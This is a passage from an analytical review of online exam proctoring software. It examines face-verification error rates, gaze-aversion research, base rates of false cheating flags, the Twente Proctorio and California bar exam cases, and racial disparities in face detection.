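Students move during an exam, so the researchers also tested photos of people with their heads turned away from the camera. Face-api.js rejected at most 5.8 percent of the right people at angles up to 45 degrees either way. It rejected 7 to 10 percent at 60 degrees, 32 to 42 percent at 75 degrees, and about 80 percent in full profile. ArcFace failed on more than half at 45 degrees. For Examplify, then, an ordinary turn of the head was a smaller problem than the paper's general warnings suggest.

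In the lighting tests, the reference photo was well lit, and the comparison photos had light from other directions that left part of the face in shadow. The FNMR of face-api.js was 17 percent in one of the two most extreme conditions but only 2.9 percent in its mirror image. In the two milder conditions, it was 7.2 and 8.2 percent. If shadow alone caused the errors, the mirrored conditions should have given similar results. Burgess and colleagues point out that an exam can begin in daylight and end after dark. That is a fair concern, but their results show only that a change of light sometimes matters, not how much it would matter in a given room.

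Repeated checks add to the risk. If each comparison wrongly fails with probability $p$, and failures are independent, the chance that an honest student fails at least once in $k$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 20 checks, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 percent gives an 18 percent chance of at least one failure, and a rate of 11.47 percent gives a 91 percent chance. Failures in a real exam aren't independent, because the student and the lighting stay the same throughout. Fewer students will therefore fail than these figures predict, but those who do will tend to fail repeatedly, which looks worse to a reviewer than a single failure.

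### What the results by race mean

In the VGGFace2 collection, face-api.js wrongly rejected 20 percent of comparisons for Black subjects and 13 percent for White subjects. Three of the other four models also rejected Black subjects more often. ArcFace had the widest gap, at 34 percent for Black subjects and 21 percent for White subjects. VGG-Face did not reject Black subjects more often, but it accepted 42 percent of strangers.

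On LFWA+, the gap for face-api.js shrank to one percentage point. That dataset provided only about 7,400 same-person comparisons across all groups, so such a small difference could easily be due to chance. On MORPH-II, face-api.js and three other models instead rejected White subjects more often than Black subjects. Four of the models rejected Asian subjects most often there, but face-api.js rejected no Asian subjects.

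So the gap depends on the photos as well as the model. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor photography can create a difference between groups, for example when a camera under-exposes dark skin or when nobody adjusts it for a very tall or short person. Prison photographers control the lighting, while pictures from an image search come from all sorts of cameras. That explanation would fit the pattern, though Burgess and colleagues didn't test it.

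NIST finds that false match rates, by contrast, vary between groups even with good photos, possibly because the model's training photos included few people from some groups. Grother shows that one algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, had a false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 that ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. Burgess and colleagues broke down only the false non-match rate by race, so a low rate for a group may partly mean that the model gives high similarity scores to everyone in that group, even when comparing different people.

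The photo collections were labelled by race, not skin tone, and nobody in them was sitting an exam. The results therefore don't show that Examplify rejected Black students seven percentage points more often than White students, or, in the case of MORPH-II, that the software is free of bias. Measuring the gap among students requires flags from real exams, such as those that a University of Louisville study examined. The paper does show that a vendor can't test a model on one set of photos and assume it will treat groups equally on another.

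### Terms that students could not refuse

Burgess and colleagues also read the legal terms and found that Examplify's placed no substantive limit on what the software could do. According to the privacy policy of Exam4, a rival program, the software looked at no data except what the exam created, and it also monitored and logged the student's activity. The researchers thought these statements contradicted each other and left students unable to give meaningful consent.

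Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem, because a law graduate who rejected the software couldn't take the exam and so couldn't become a licensed lawyer. The paper recommends offering a real alternative, either a computer that the institution provides or a paper exam with a live proctor.

### What face verification achieves now

Face-api.js is a poor guide to the accuracy of the algorithms a vendor could buy today. In an example from Grother, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. He lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

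Neurotechnology reports NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, when the table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The company competes in the test, but the figures for the best and median algorithms are NIST's or come directly from its table.

| Photos compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border webcam photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
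| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Of these, the kiosk photos are the closest to exam conditions. Travellers cooperated, but no officer adjusted the camera, so many faces were tilted downwards, some were partly outside the picture, and some pictures included other people. The best algorithm failed about 17 times as often on these photos as on mugshots.

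The median kiosk result, 13.17 percent, is higher than the 11.47 percent for face-api.js but not worse, because NIST fixed the false match rate (FMR) at 1 in 100,000, while face-api.js accepted about one stranger in ten. An exam board worried about a friend taking the test could tolerate a much higher FMR than a border agency, perhaps 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a modern algorithm would reject fewer honest students than the table shows.

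Better algorithms may not reduce the remaining errors by much, because many of them probably come from the pictures. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the lowest error rate fell only from 3.94 to 3.34 percent on kiosk photos and from 0.21 to 0.20 percent on mugshots.

### From a benchmark to a bedroom

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions within which face recognition should work. These cover head angle, lighting, blur, resolution, expression and anything that hides the face. His strictest version allows the head to turn or nod only 5 degrees from straight ahead. Leading algorithms now handle far more than that, but a student looking down at a keyboard in a dim bedroom may be outside several limits at once. In low light, a cheap camera lengthens the exposure, which blurs movement, or amplifies the signal, which adds grain.

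Bad pictures can also produce false matches. Grother shows that faces only 32 by 24 pixels in size can give high similarity scores for different people, and that turning the head raises the rates of both false matches and false non-matches. A threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 on good portraits may therefore give a higher rate on webcam images.

When NIST (2021) published a study of face recognition for air travel, it quoted Grother as saying, "We do not focus on cameras, which are an influential variable", and recommended further tests with the actual equipment. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests software that rates picture quality and could show users what is wrong with a picture. A proctoring product could use these ratings to ask for more light before flagging a possible identity problem, although the software misses some pictures that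 later cause a failure.

Trials with complete products give much higher error rates than NIST's tables. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people use their own phones to photograph an ID card and take a selfie for five commercial systems. This is close to the identity check at the start of an exam. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of people, three others rejected 14 to 16 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent. Three of the five products used face-matching algorithms that NIST had tested.

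A rejection in that study could come from any step, including a blurred picture of the card or a failed check that the selfie showed a live person, so the figures aren't false non-match rates for face matching alone. The overall rejection rate is still what matters to someone trying to get into an exam. One system rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain, while the most accurate system showed no such difference for any group.

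The US Department of Homeland Security separately tested how well 16 systems matched selfies to ID documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers used three phone models at a test centre, and that five systems met all the department's goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems failed to match more than half of genuine selfie and ID pairs, possibly because of how they were configured. For the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. This is relevant to exams because a student who recruits a stand-in would probably choose someone of the same sex and about the same age.

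None of these trials covers the repeated comparisons made during an exam. Those should be easier when the reference is a webcam picture taken an hour earlier in the same room. Vendors could measure how accurate they are from their own recordings.

### Would a person do better?

Burgess and colleagues considered human verification much fairer than the models they tested, and advised institutions that kept automated checks to have several people from different backgrounds review the results. That was sensible advice for face-api.js, but Grother's evidence makes it less convincing today. He concludes that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when those people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from a group they seldom see. That description largely fits a vendor's proctor who checks strangers against ID cards all day.

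People may still do better than face-matching software at telling twins and siblings apart, and at recognizing faces they know. If a check fails, an instructor who has taught the student all term is probably a better judge than the proctor, at least in a class small enough for the instructor to know everyone.

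## Does a flag show that someone cheated?

A gaze flag is based on the assumption that a test taker who looks away from the screen may be looking at something forbidden. Psychologists have studied looking away, which they call gaze aversion, for about fifty years and mostly connect it with thinking.

### Looking away to think

In *Why and When Do You Look Away When Trying to Remember?*, Servais, Préa and colleagues used a setup fairly close to an exam, because participants faced a screen and the experimenter sat behind them. Thirty-two people aged 19 to 44 each heard 48 questions that asked them to remember an event from their own lives, and they pressed a key when they had found one. An infrared eye tracker and a camcorder recorded them, and the researchers counted a gaze aversion whenever the eyes left the screen for more than half a second.

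Thirty of the 32 participants looked away while searching their memory, in 39 percent of the analysable trials. They typically looked away about a second after the question ended and continued for 6 seconds. They most often looked down or down-left, where a student might keep a phone or notes. People looked away more often when a memory took effort to find and rarely when it came to mind at once. One person looked away in 5 percent of trials and another in 91 percent.

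The rate in an exam is probably lower than 39 percent. Participants in the experiment had nothing to read, because the screen was plain grey and the questions were spoken. Recalling one's own life also seems to prompt more looking away than other mental tasks do. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat a six-second look at the desk as strange.

In 73 percent of these looks, the head did not move. Software that registers only head turns, such as Constructor's, would therefore miss most people who look away to think, along with any cheater who moves only the eyes. Software that measures eye movement could register both groups but could not distinguish between them, even without webcam errors of several degrees.

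Experiments with a human questioner found the same link between difficulty and looking away. In *Gaze aversion* (2005), Doherty-Sneddon and Phelps put arithmetic, reasoning and memory questions to 36 eight-year-olds, either face to face or over a live video link. The children looked away more in person, so self-consciousness probably plays a part, but harder questions strongly increased looking away in both settings. *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy* compared people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, with matched controls. Participants looked away from the experimenter's face 83 percent of the time while thinking about an answer, but only 23 percent while listening and 21 percent while speaking. The two groups behaved similarly. A face is more distracting than a page of text, so the 83 percent figure would not apply to someone taking an exam on a laptop.

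Looking away may also help people remember. In five experiments, Glenberg, Schroeder and Robertson (*Averting the Gaze Disengages the Environment and Facilitates Remembering*, 1998) found that people looked away more as questions got harder, and performed better when they looked away. Embarrassment alone could not explain why they looked away more. Servais and colleagues found no such benefit, as memories contained about 6.4 details whether or not the person had looked away.

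If hard questions make students look away, gaze flags will cluster on the hardest questions and on the students who find the exam hardest. An instructor who already suspects those students may take the pattern as confirmation.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a detector is usually right, most of its flags can be wrong when few people cheat. For example, if 20 of 1,000 test takers cheat, software that flags 80 percent of cheaters and 5 percent of honest students would flag 16 cheaters and 49 of the 980 honest students. Only 16 of the 65 flagged students, about a quarter, would have cheated.

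If $b$ is the base rate (the share of test takers who cheat), $s$ the share of cheaters the software flags and $f$ the share of honest students it flags, then

$$P(\text{cheated} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The table changes one number at a time.

| Hypothetical exam with 1,000 test takers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% cheat; software flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest | 16 | 49 | 25% |
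| Software flags every cheater | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Software flags only 1% of honest students | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 10% cheat | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.5% cheat | 4 | 50 | 7% |

Catching every cheater would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because the software missed only four, while cutting the false flags would raise it a great deal. The base rate, meaning the share of candidates who cheat, has the largest effect, and the software doesn't determine it. The same product, with the same settings, could be right about two flags in three on one exam and one in fourteen on another. Exam boards rarely know the base rate, so they can't tell which of these figures is closer to their own.

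A flag in the first row multiplies the odds of cheating by $s/f = 16$, raising them from 1:49 to 16:49. That increase justifies a closer look at the recording. But with this software, about 6 percent of test takers would have to cheat before a flagged student was more likely than not to have cheated.

Gaze flags on the same student are far from independent, because a student who looks at the ceiling to think on question 3 will do it again on question 9. The tenth flag of this kind therefore adds almost nothing to the first. A second flag would multiply the odds of cheating by 16 again, and raise the probability to 84 percent, only if it were independent of the first.

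### The Twente experiment

The 80 percent and 5 percent above are invented. Measuring the real figures requires knowing who cheated, and the simplest way to know is to ask people to cheat. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues did this at the University of Twente in the Netherlands for their 2021 paper, *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*.

Thirty computer science students took a test like one from their first year. The university paid them, and their marks did not count. Six were to cheat without getting caught, five were to act nervously but stay honest, and 19 were to behave as they would in a real exam. Six staff members, who did not know the students' roles, then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording.

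Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters as suspicious. The reviewers caught one of them and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The cheater they caught got answers from a friend over a voice call, and Proctorio locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens. Others ran the exam beside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer on which they could search the web. Neither Proctorio nor the reviewers detected the virtual machines.

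Proctorio also flagged no honest student as suspicious, but only because nobody reached a suspicion level of 60 or more, which its default settings count as high. The highest score, 51, went to an honest student, and the highest-scoring cheater got 48.

A university might instead review the highest scores, whatever they are. The researchers cite advice from Eindhoven University of Technology to check the top fifth by hand, and one cheater fell into that group. Knowing who had cheated, they then looked for settings that would put each of the other cheaters in the top fifth, but no combination worked for three of the six cheaters.

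One cheater used paper notes, photographed questions for a friend and looked up answers on his phone, which is the sort of cheating gaze monitoring should detect. Bergmans and colleagues noted that the head and eye movements of one cheater, apparently this one, did not differ enough from those of other students. Some students were flagged for looking away when they were restless or working out an answer on paper.

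Six cheaters are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that Proctorio's detection rate is close to zero. If Proctorio normally caught 40 percent of such people, it would still miss all six about one time in 20. The result does make a rate of 80 percent very unlikely for cheating of this kind. The cheaters were skilled with computers and could compare plans. The researchers had also asked them to concentrate on technical methods, partly because an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly ever detect cheat sheets. The experiment is therefore a harder test than most exams would be, and it provides more evidence about detecting virtual machines than about tracking eyes.

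Proctorio spokesman David Lux responded by referring Motherboard to three other studies of online proctoring with larger samples from several disciplines. A larger sample helps only if the researchers know who cheated, and nobody seems to have published a bigger experiment on a commercial product where the researchers knew this. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, still found little peer-reviewed evidence that proctoring detects cheating.

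### The California bar exam

California held its first online bar exam in October 2020. According to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*, 8,920 people completed it remotely with ExamSoft's software, and 3,190 of them, or 36 percent, had their recordings flagged for review. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) reported that the reasons included having food or a phone in the room and looking off-screen.

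| Stage | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,190 | 100% |
| Cleared without a notice | 2,758 | 86% |
| Sent a notice of a possible violation | 432 | 14% |
| Violation affirmed by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 1.5% |
| Still pending on that date | 6 | 0.2% |

Not all of the 47 had cheated. Some had left the camera's view or had food and drink beside them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). At most about one flagged candidate in 60 ended up with a violation of any kind.

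That is not quite the same as the share of flags that were correct. The bar required clear and convincing evidence, which a webcam recording of someone glancing down seldom provides, so some cheaters were probably cleared. The numbers also leave out any cheaters the software never flagged. But the software flagged 36 percent of candidates, far too many for a flag to be strong evidence of cheating. Even if it had flagged every cheater, a flag would have less than tripled the chance that a candidate had cheated.

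Most of the notices also turned out to be wrong, or at least impossible to support. Judging by the figures, the bar withdrew 379 of the 432. A spokesperson told the ABA Journal that staff had reviewed the flagged videos before sending notices. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, said the bar had sent them without anyone reviewing the files, to save time. If staff did review the videos, they screened out too few of the flags. Lawyers for the candidates said the notices cited such things as eyes that were intermittently out of the webcam's view and audio that did not work.

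New York's examiners also used ExamSoft, for 5,150 remote candidates, and investigated 13 of them. Texas sent notices to fewer than 20 of its 1,116 remote candidates. The share of candidates who received notices in California was about 19 times the share investigated in New York, but cheating was surely not 19 times as common there. Greg Sarab, who ran a rival software company, thought that some states had acted on harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others ignored.

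### Does human review solve the problem?

Vendors usually answer complaints about false flags by saying that schools decide whether a student cheated. The digital rights group EFF objects that companies advertise how well their tools catch cheating, then hold schools responsible when something goes wrong. Both positions depend on what schools do with the flags.

Flags often go unreviewed. In May 2021, ProctorU, the academic division of Meazure Learning, announced that it would stop selling proctoring without a human proctor (ProctorU, 2021). Its data showed that schools and testing organisations reviewed only about 11 percent of the sessions that the software had tagged as suspicious. Meazure's more recent figure of 10 percent may well come from this data.

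ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where it said faculty had reviewed just 14 percent of flagged sessions, but that figure covers only courses whose instructors had declined help with the reviews. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, explains that a department at the university offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors, and 73 percent of the instructors declined. In the other courses, the department reviewed more than 90 percent of alerts. Iowa then made departmental review the default, which suggests that a university can fix this problem by assigning the reviews to someone.

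ProctorU also made its decision because software flags students for rubbing their eyes or for a barking dog, which increases the chance of an unfair accusation, and because it leaves instructors with too much work. The company estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, so even an instructor who spent nine hours would skip most of each recording. Twente's reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the highlights instead. A reviewer who watches only the flagged moments can dismiss false flags but will rarely find a cheater the software missed.

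In *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, McFarland (2021), ProctorU's chief executive, claimed that 85 percent fewer incidents reach the faculty when a trained proctor is involved. ProctorU sells the services of such proctors, and fewer flags aren't necessarily more accurate ones. In the hypothetical exam above, an 85 percent cut would leave about 10 of the 65 flags. If the proctor removed correct and wrong flags in equal proportion, three-quarters of the remaining 10 would still be wrong. McFarland also conceded that people are not always good at telling cheating from normal behaviour on video.

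How much a reviewer can add depends on the kind of flag. A reviewer can easily hear that a flagged noise was a dog. The University of Iowa's *Sample Messages* include a template for telling students that sound in the room caused their high suspicion level and that the instructor does not believe they cheated. With a gaze flag, the reviewer sees only what the software already registered, such as a student looking down for six seconds. Laptop cameras show nothing below the chest, as the Twente reviewers complained, so the recording cannot show whether a phone was on the student's lap. The reviewer has to guess, and may treat the flag as further evidence even though it is based on the same glance.

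### A student accused over her eye movements

C. Christine Fair, a professor at Georgetown University, judged such a case as an investigating officer for the university's honor council. In *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating*, Fair (2023) describes a student who was recorded by Panopto, a video program, during about a dozen online quizzes. The program flagged her repeated eye movements, and on that evidence alone her instructor accused her of looking up answers.

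Fair watched hours of the recordings. In most of the quizzes, the student often looked away, usually up and to her right. Fair told the instructor and the council that people commonly do this when they try to remember something.

The instructor replied with data on each question. The student had looked away most in the quizzes she scored lowest on, and had spent the most time on the questions where she looked away. The instructor concluded that she had been searching for answers she didn't know. Fair thought she had been trying to recall them and had run out of time.

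Both explanations predict that the student would look away and slow down on hard questions, so neither observation helps much in choosing between them. The low scores slightly favour Fair's explanation, since someone reading the answers should get more of them right, although a student can also search for answers and fail to find them. The number of quizzes doesn't help either, since people can have a preferred direction when they look away. In the experiment by Servais and colleagues, 20 of the 30 people who looked away had one, and four of them favoured up and to the right.

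Fair's argument is weaker where she cites older research that linked the direction of a look to the type of question and to which half of the brain was at work. Servais and colleagues found that people have personal habits but no typical direction, so an instructor shouldn't use the direction as evidence for or against a student. Fair's main conclusion doesn't depend on the older research. She recommends that universities never find a student guilty on eye movements alone and that they reopen past cases decided only on that evidence.

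Evidence from outside the video could corroborate a gaze flag. For example, an answer might match a website word for word, a log might show visits to other pages, or the student might be unable to explain her own working afterwards. Such evidence would be about as strong without the flag.

### Does proctoring deter cheating anyway?

A camera may prevent cheating even if its software catches nobody. Most of the Twente students believed proctoring would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. They also note that none of their cheaters tried anything as obvious as sitting with a friend and working together, presumably because any proctor would notice.

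Exam scores offer some support. In a study by Dendir and Maxwell, average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 percentage points after they introduced Respondus Monitor, which suggests that many students had been cheating before. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cautions that the 648 students took the courses in different terms, so the drop may also reflect stress from the camera and other differences between cohorts.

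Stress is the main rival explanation for results of this kind, and an experiment by Karim, Kaminsky and Behrend (2014) helps to separate it from cheating. They randomly assigned 295 people to take two ability tests with or without remote proctoring. Only one of the tests had answers that people could find online. Stress should lower scores on both tests, while deterrence should lower them only on the searchable one. Proctored participants did worse only on the searchable test, which suggests deterrence. However, Bergmans and colleagues report that 30 percent of people withdrew from the proctored condition and 19 percent from the unproctored one. If the would-be cheaters left, proctoring would have screened them out instead of changing their behaviour.

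Other studies have mostly found the same, though the effect is modest. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which unproctored test takers scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than proctored ones. The gap was larger when people could look up the answers. Of 14 more recent studies that compared scores, nine found lower scores under proctoring. One Chinese study, however, found more cheating with a proctor than without, and reminders about academic integrity reduced cheating in both conditions.

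Scherrer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 226 people, who took a two-hour intelligence test at home for a fixed payment. Of these, 77 refused to be recorded on camera, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to be recorded (74) or unrecorded (75). Overall scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. Recorded participants did slightly worse on memory tasks, where notes or a photo of the screen would help, and slightly better on reasoning and speed, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

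This is weak evidence against deterrence. The participants had little reason to cheat because they gained nothing from a high score. With groups of about 75, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least nearly half a standard deviation, and would usually miss one of 0.20. The result suggests that a camera matters little when a test is hard to cheat on and nobody has much to gain.

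The researchers also watched the 74 recordings for cheating, mostly at eight times normal speed, and found three clear cases. One participant photographed the screen with a phone that was visible only when it briefly rose above the desk. At least 4 percent of the recordings therefore involved cheating, but the true share could be higher because the webcam could not show what was on the participants' screens.

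In real exams, online proctoring may deter cheating about as well as an invigilator in a hall. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* examined grades in a Dutch economics programme and found no convincing evidence that students cheated more when proctored online than face to face. However, suspicious grade patterns are an indirect measure of cheating and would not reveal a few careful cheaters.

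None of these results shows that gaze flags are accurate. Scherrer and colleagues used a plain recording with no automatic flags, and the other studies compared some form of proctoring with none, so none isolates the effect of gaze monitoring. An exam board could measure that effect by telling every student that the camera is on, telling a randomly chosen half that software also tracks their eyes, and comparing the two groups' scores on searchable questions. If the groups did equally well, the board could switch off the gaze flags and keep whatever deterrence the camera provides.

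Deterrence may also fade. McFarland expected that students who received their marks the next morning would realise nobody could have watched all the recordings. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a live proctor watch a small group without recording it. They expect this to prevent casual cheating equally well, but did not test it.

Gaze flags may lower exam scores in a way that a plain recording does not. A student who knows that the software flags looking away may force herself to stare at the screen while she thinks. If Glenberg and his colleagues are right that looking away helps people remember, she will answer fewer questions correctly, and her instructor will receive a report with no flags.

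## Are darker-skinned and foreign test takers flagged more often?

At the University of Louisville, proctoring software gave darker-skinned students about five times as many flags as lighter-skinned ones. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues examined Respondus Monitor's autumn 2020 reports on about 357 students, using one exam from each of four large science courses.

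The researchers judged skin tone from the photo each student took before the exam, using an expanded version of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin colour. One researcher rated every student on six levels, and a second re-rated 40 of the photos. Their ratings matched exactly for only 47 percent of those photos but were within one level of each other for 97.5 percent, so the team merged the six levels into three groups.

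| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap between the darker and lighter groups, as one would expect if the software had trouble finding darker faces.

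Darker-skinned students were also significantly more likely than either other group to have a medium or high priority score, though most students (82 percent) had a low one. When the researchers compared students by race instead of skin tone, the only significant difference was between Black and White students. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and White students for 0.85.

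The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. One recording in the study had 57 flags, enough to raise the average of a group of 41 students by 1.4, so the true ratio could be well below five, or above it. The finding that darker-skinned students got more flags is fairly secure because the researchers used rank-based statistical tests, which a few extreme recordings can't dominate.

### Darker-skinned women

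Overall, men and women had similar flag counts and priority scores. The software detected men's faces slightly less of the time, although the researchers had expected the opposite from earlier research on face analysis.

Darker-skinned women got 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women and 4.36 times as many as women with medium skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that darker-skinned women faced the greatest bias, much more than darker-skinned men. The evidence for the difference among women is stronger than the evidence for the difference between darker-skinned women and men. The study had only 24 darker-skinned women and 17 darker-skinned men, and with so few men, even a large difference from lighter-skinned men might not reach statistical significance. The software detected the faces of darker-skinned women and men at similar rates, 78 and 81 percent of the time. Darker-skinned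 women also had significantly more flags than any other group for internet interruptions, which are unrelated to recognizing faces.

### Behaviour, lighting or software

To check whether darker-skinned students had behaved differently, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still in the system, which deletes the data of students who graduate or leave. They looked for signs such as a second screen, conversations about the exam and repeated looks off camera, and found possible cheating in 12 recordings. Nine of these showed White students, and none showed a Black student.

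This gives no support to the idea that more cheating explains the extra flags, but it doesn't show that Black students cheat less. If they made up about a ninth of the sample, as darker-skinned students did, 12 randomly chosen recordings would include none of them nearly a quarter of the time. Eight of the 12 recordings had a low priority score, so an instructor who opened only those with medium and high scores would have missed most of the suspicious behaviour the researchers found.

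Students in every group leaned on their hands, covered part of their faces or left the picture, and the researchers found no significant difference between groups. However, they noted only whether a student did these things, not how often, so behaviour could still explain some of the gap in face detection, though probably not much. It would explain the whole gap only if darker-skinned students had spent an extra seventh of the exam out of view, and someone watching the recordings would probably have noticed that.

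Lighting is a more plausible explanation. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind them or to one side, while lighter-skinned students more often had it in front. The difference was small, and the position of the light did not predict flags across all students. Lighting also did not differ between racial groups, although Black students got more flags than White students. Yoder-Himes and colleagues think lighting may contribute but can't explain the whole gap. A badly placed light could still matter more for darker-skinned students, and an average across all students would hide that.

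The study is least informative about internet connections. Darker-skinned students had slightly more interruptions, but the software often saved no video for students with slow connections, so those students are missing from the data.

### The same flag can mean less

If software wrongly flags one group more often, a flag is weaker evidence of cheating for people in that group. In the earlier hypothetical exam, where 2 percent of students cheat and the software flags 5 percent of honest ones, about a quarter of flagged students had cheated. If the software flags 15 percent of honest students in a second group and everything else stays the same, only about 10 percent of the flagged students in that group had cheated. An instructor who treats flags from both groups alike will be wrong more often about the second group.

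Careful review can't remove the whole difference. Even a reviewer who never accuses an honest student will open more recordings from the group flagged more often, and may notice rule-breaking there that would have gone unseen in the other group.

The study did not measure accusations or penalties, so it is unknown what happened to the Louisville students afterwards. University records showed only three misconduct cases in which the software was supporting evidence, and none in which it was the main evidence. But instructors told the researchers that people often use the software to identify cheating and seldom report those cases to the college.

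Proctoring companies have advised darker-skinned students to use extra light. The Louisville lighting data give this advice some support, but Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that students who receive it learn, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently. They worry that the stress could lower the students' marks, though the study did not test this.

### What has changed in Respondus Monitor

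The software in the Louisville study is now six years old. Respondus' *Algorithm Fairness* states that the company systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by age, gender, skin tone and other factors, and trains them on real, annotated data. It cites a white paper that used Casual Conversations, a set of videos Facebook released for this kind of testing. This doesn't directly answer the Louisville study, and a test on Facebook's videos can't show how many flags students get in their own rooms.

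According to Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor*, face detection can now find faces in very dark rooms. The software also prompts students to tilt the camera when only the top of the face is in view. Both changes should reduce false flags, but they may not close the gap, because a detector can improve for everyone and still miss some groups more often. Respondus could check by repeating the Louisville comparison with current recordings.

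Universities have had to manage the problem themselves. The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* warns that face detection has a problem with darker skin, mostly because of lighting, and that this can lead to proctoring warnings. Thompson's *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement* told University of Alabama staff that Respondus had switched off face detection for all the university's users because of "concerns" about how it worked. It is unclear whether those concerns involved skin tone.

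### "Unable to identify your face"

Before New York's online bar exam in 2020, Areeb Khan tried to sign in to a practice exam on ExamSoft's Examplify and got the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that he added more light and then tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. He was able to sign in only after days of exchanges with customer service. Khan suspected that his dark skin was the cause. ExamSoft said its identification process was unbiased.

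In 2021, two students of colour told YR Media's *Surveillance Simulator* that ExamSoft's technology had also failed to detect them at first, which delayed their practice test for the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

These accounts can't show whether darker-skinned candidates had more trouble than others. The face-matching model inside Examplify rejected Black subjects more often in some, but not all, of Burgess and colleagues' photo tests. It also made so many errors overall that many White candidates probably got the same message. Bar examiners had thousands of candidates, so they could have settled the question by counting failed sign-ins by race.

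Three students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made similar complaints about Honorlock. They said the software had wrongly paused their exams because it failed to register their faces, and they blamed their skin tone. Inside Higher Ed reports that the university turned off the optional pause in response. Honorlock disputed the students' explanation and suggested that they had been looking down or away. Even if Honorlock was right, the software had paused exams for something students often do.

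### A test of Proctorio's face detector

Proctorio said it had heard of "fewer than five" cases in which race caused a problem with face recognition. Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and student at a college that used Proctorio, doubted this and looked inside the company's Chrome extension. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that she found face detection files with the same names as files from OpenCV, a free computer vision library, and that the two sets of models gave identical results on the same faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted reproduced her analysis.

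Satheesan then ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a photo collection with labels for race and ethnicity.

| Label on the image | Share of images in which the models missed the face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latino | 33% |

In some pictures the models found a White face and missed a Black face beside it in nearly the same pose. But the models missed fewer Southeast Asian and Indian faces than White ones, so skin colour alone doesn't explain the whole table.

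Proctorio has described its method as based on Haar features, which suggests one reason why dark faces cause trouble. A Haar detector adds up the brightness $I$ of the pixels in one rectangle, $A$, and subtracts the total for a neighbouring rectangle, $B$:

$$h = \sum_{p \in A} I(p) - \sum_{p \in B} I(p)$$

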